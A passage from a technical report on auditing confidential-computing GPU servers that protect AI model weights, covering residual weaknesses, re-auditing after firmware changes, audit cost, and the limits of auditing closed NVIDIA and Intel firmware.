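| Plaintext call headers and queue pointers | Which management calls the driver makes | Accept for weights, and ask NVIDIA for a fix | A new driver, or a published attack |
| Unexplained fields in BAR0 | Unknown | Leave open until the scans with a running model are complete | NVIDIA publishes a description |
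| Tokenizer lookups | Prompts | Fix with an oblivious tokenizer if prompts are secret | The tokenizer changes |
| A device on the memory bus | Data keys and attestation keys | Accept only with good physical security | Servers move, or the list of likely attackers changes |

The decisions depend on the threat model. If it also included states with physical access to this server, the owner could no longer accept the last weakness, and no server setting would fix it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes a similar case for AMD guests, an attack that AMD does not plan to fix because it requires access to the motherboard.

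### Repeat after changes

An audit applies only to the versions tested. Gu and colleagues tested the H100 with drivers 550 and 570, and NVIDIA has released several more since. New firmware can add an interface, a new kernel can restore a driver the owner removed, and a new model may skip some of its weights in a way the old one didn't.

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be impractical. The register scans and attestation tests can run automatically after every firmware or driver update. The traces need repeating when the CPU software or the model architecture changes, or when a processor update affects the caches or memory management. When a new attack appears, the auditor should review the list of interfaces again.

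Meta has a mechanism that could enforce this. Its base software images expire within weeks, and its model images within months. It also publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and each list is valid for one day. An owner could give every audited image an expiry date in the key server's policy. If nobody repeated the audit in time, a server running that image would not get its key at its next restart. Meta also says it would consider turning the service off if a serious flaw had no fix, a decision that is easier to make before an incident than during one.

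### Is it worth the cost?

The two audits of WhatsApp's AI service together took about 175 working days, counting each of Trail of Bits' weeks as five days. The server in the example is simpler because it has no phones or anonymous routing to protect, but tracing and fuzzing would still take specialists weeks.

Confidential mode also has practical drawbacks. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, some CUDA features don't work in it, and older versions of QEMU need a host with twice as much memory as its guests can use. NVIDIA also recommends a recent version of OpenSSL to speed up encryption. Such tuning accounts for some of the difference between the small and large slowdowns researchers have measured.

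Cost is a weak reason for a company with an expensive model to skip a full audit, because one audit can cover thousands of servers that run the same image on the same hardware. For a small company that rents a single server, a full audit may cost more than the weights are worth. The company can still remove unused interfaces, refuse migration and debugging, and require current patches. These steps take days and block several of the most damaging attacks that researchers have demonstrated. The company could also ask the cloud provider to publish scans and traces for its standard images, so that each customer doesn't have to repeat the work.

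### Can anyone audit closed firmware?

Closed firmware is the more serious objection. Intel and Microsoft acknowledged in their joint review that everything they examined relied on MCHECK, whose source code none of the three TDX reviews covered. Kodalapura reports that five internal Intel events, one of them on MCHECK, found 76 vulnerabilities in TDX and its supporting software, and that Intel dealt with them in its fourth-generation and later Xeons. This is reassuring about Intel's effort, but it also shows how many flaws there were to find, and outsiders can't repeat the work.

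Outsiders know even less about NVIDIA's firmware. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of the GPU's processors produces its attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names one and NVIDIA's patents name another. They argue that this doesn't affect security, since both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is true as long as both processors are sound, but an auditor can't check either.

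Still, researchers have found serious flaws without the vendor's source code. Borrello and colleagues found ÆPIC Leak by scanning, and Gu and colleagues found the plaintext headers by recording traffic. An outside audit can therefore reveal bad behaviour in closed firmware, but it can't prove there is none. It is well worth doing if the feared attacker is a cloud administrator, who has to work with the same closed firmware. It gives much less assurance against a state that could obtain the source code or pressure the manufacturer. An owner who fears that kind of attacker should keep the most valuable weights off rented machines, or at least on as few as possible.
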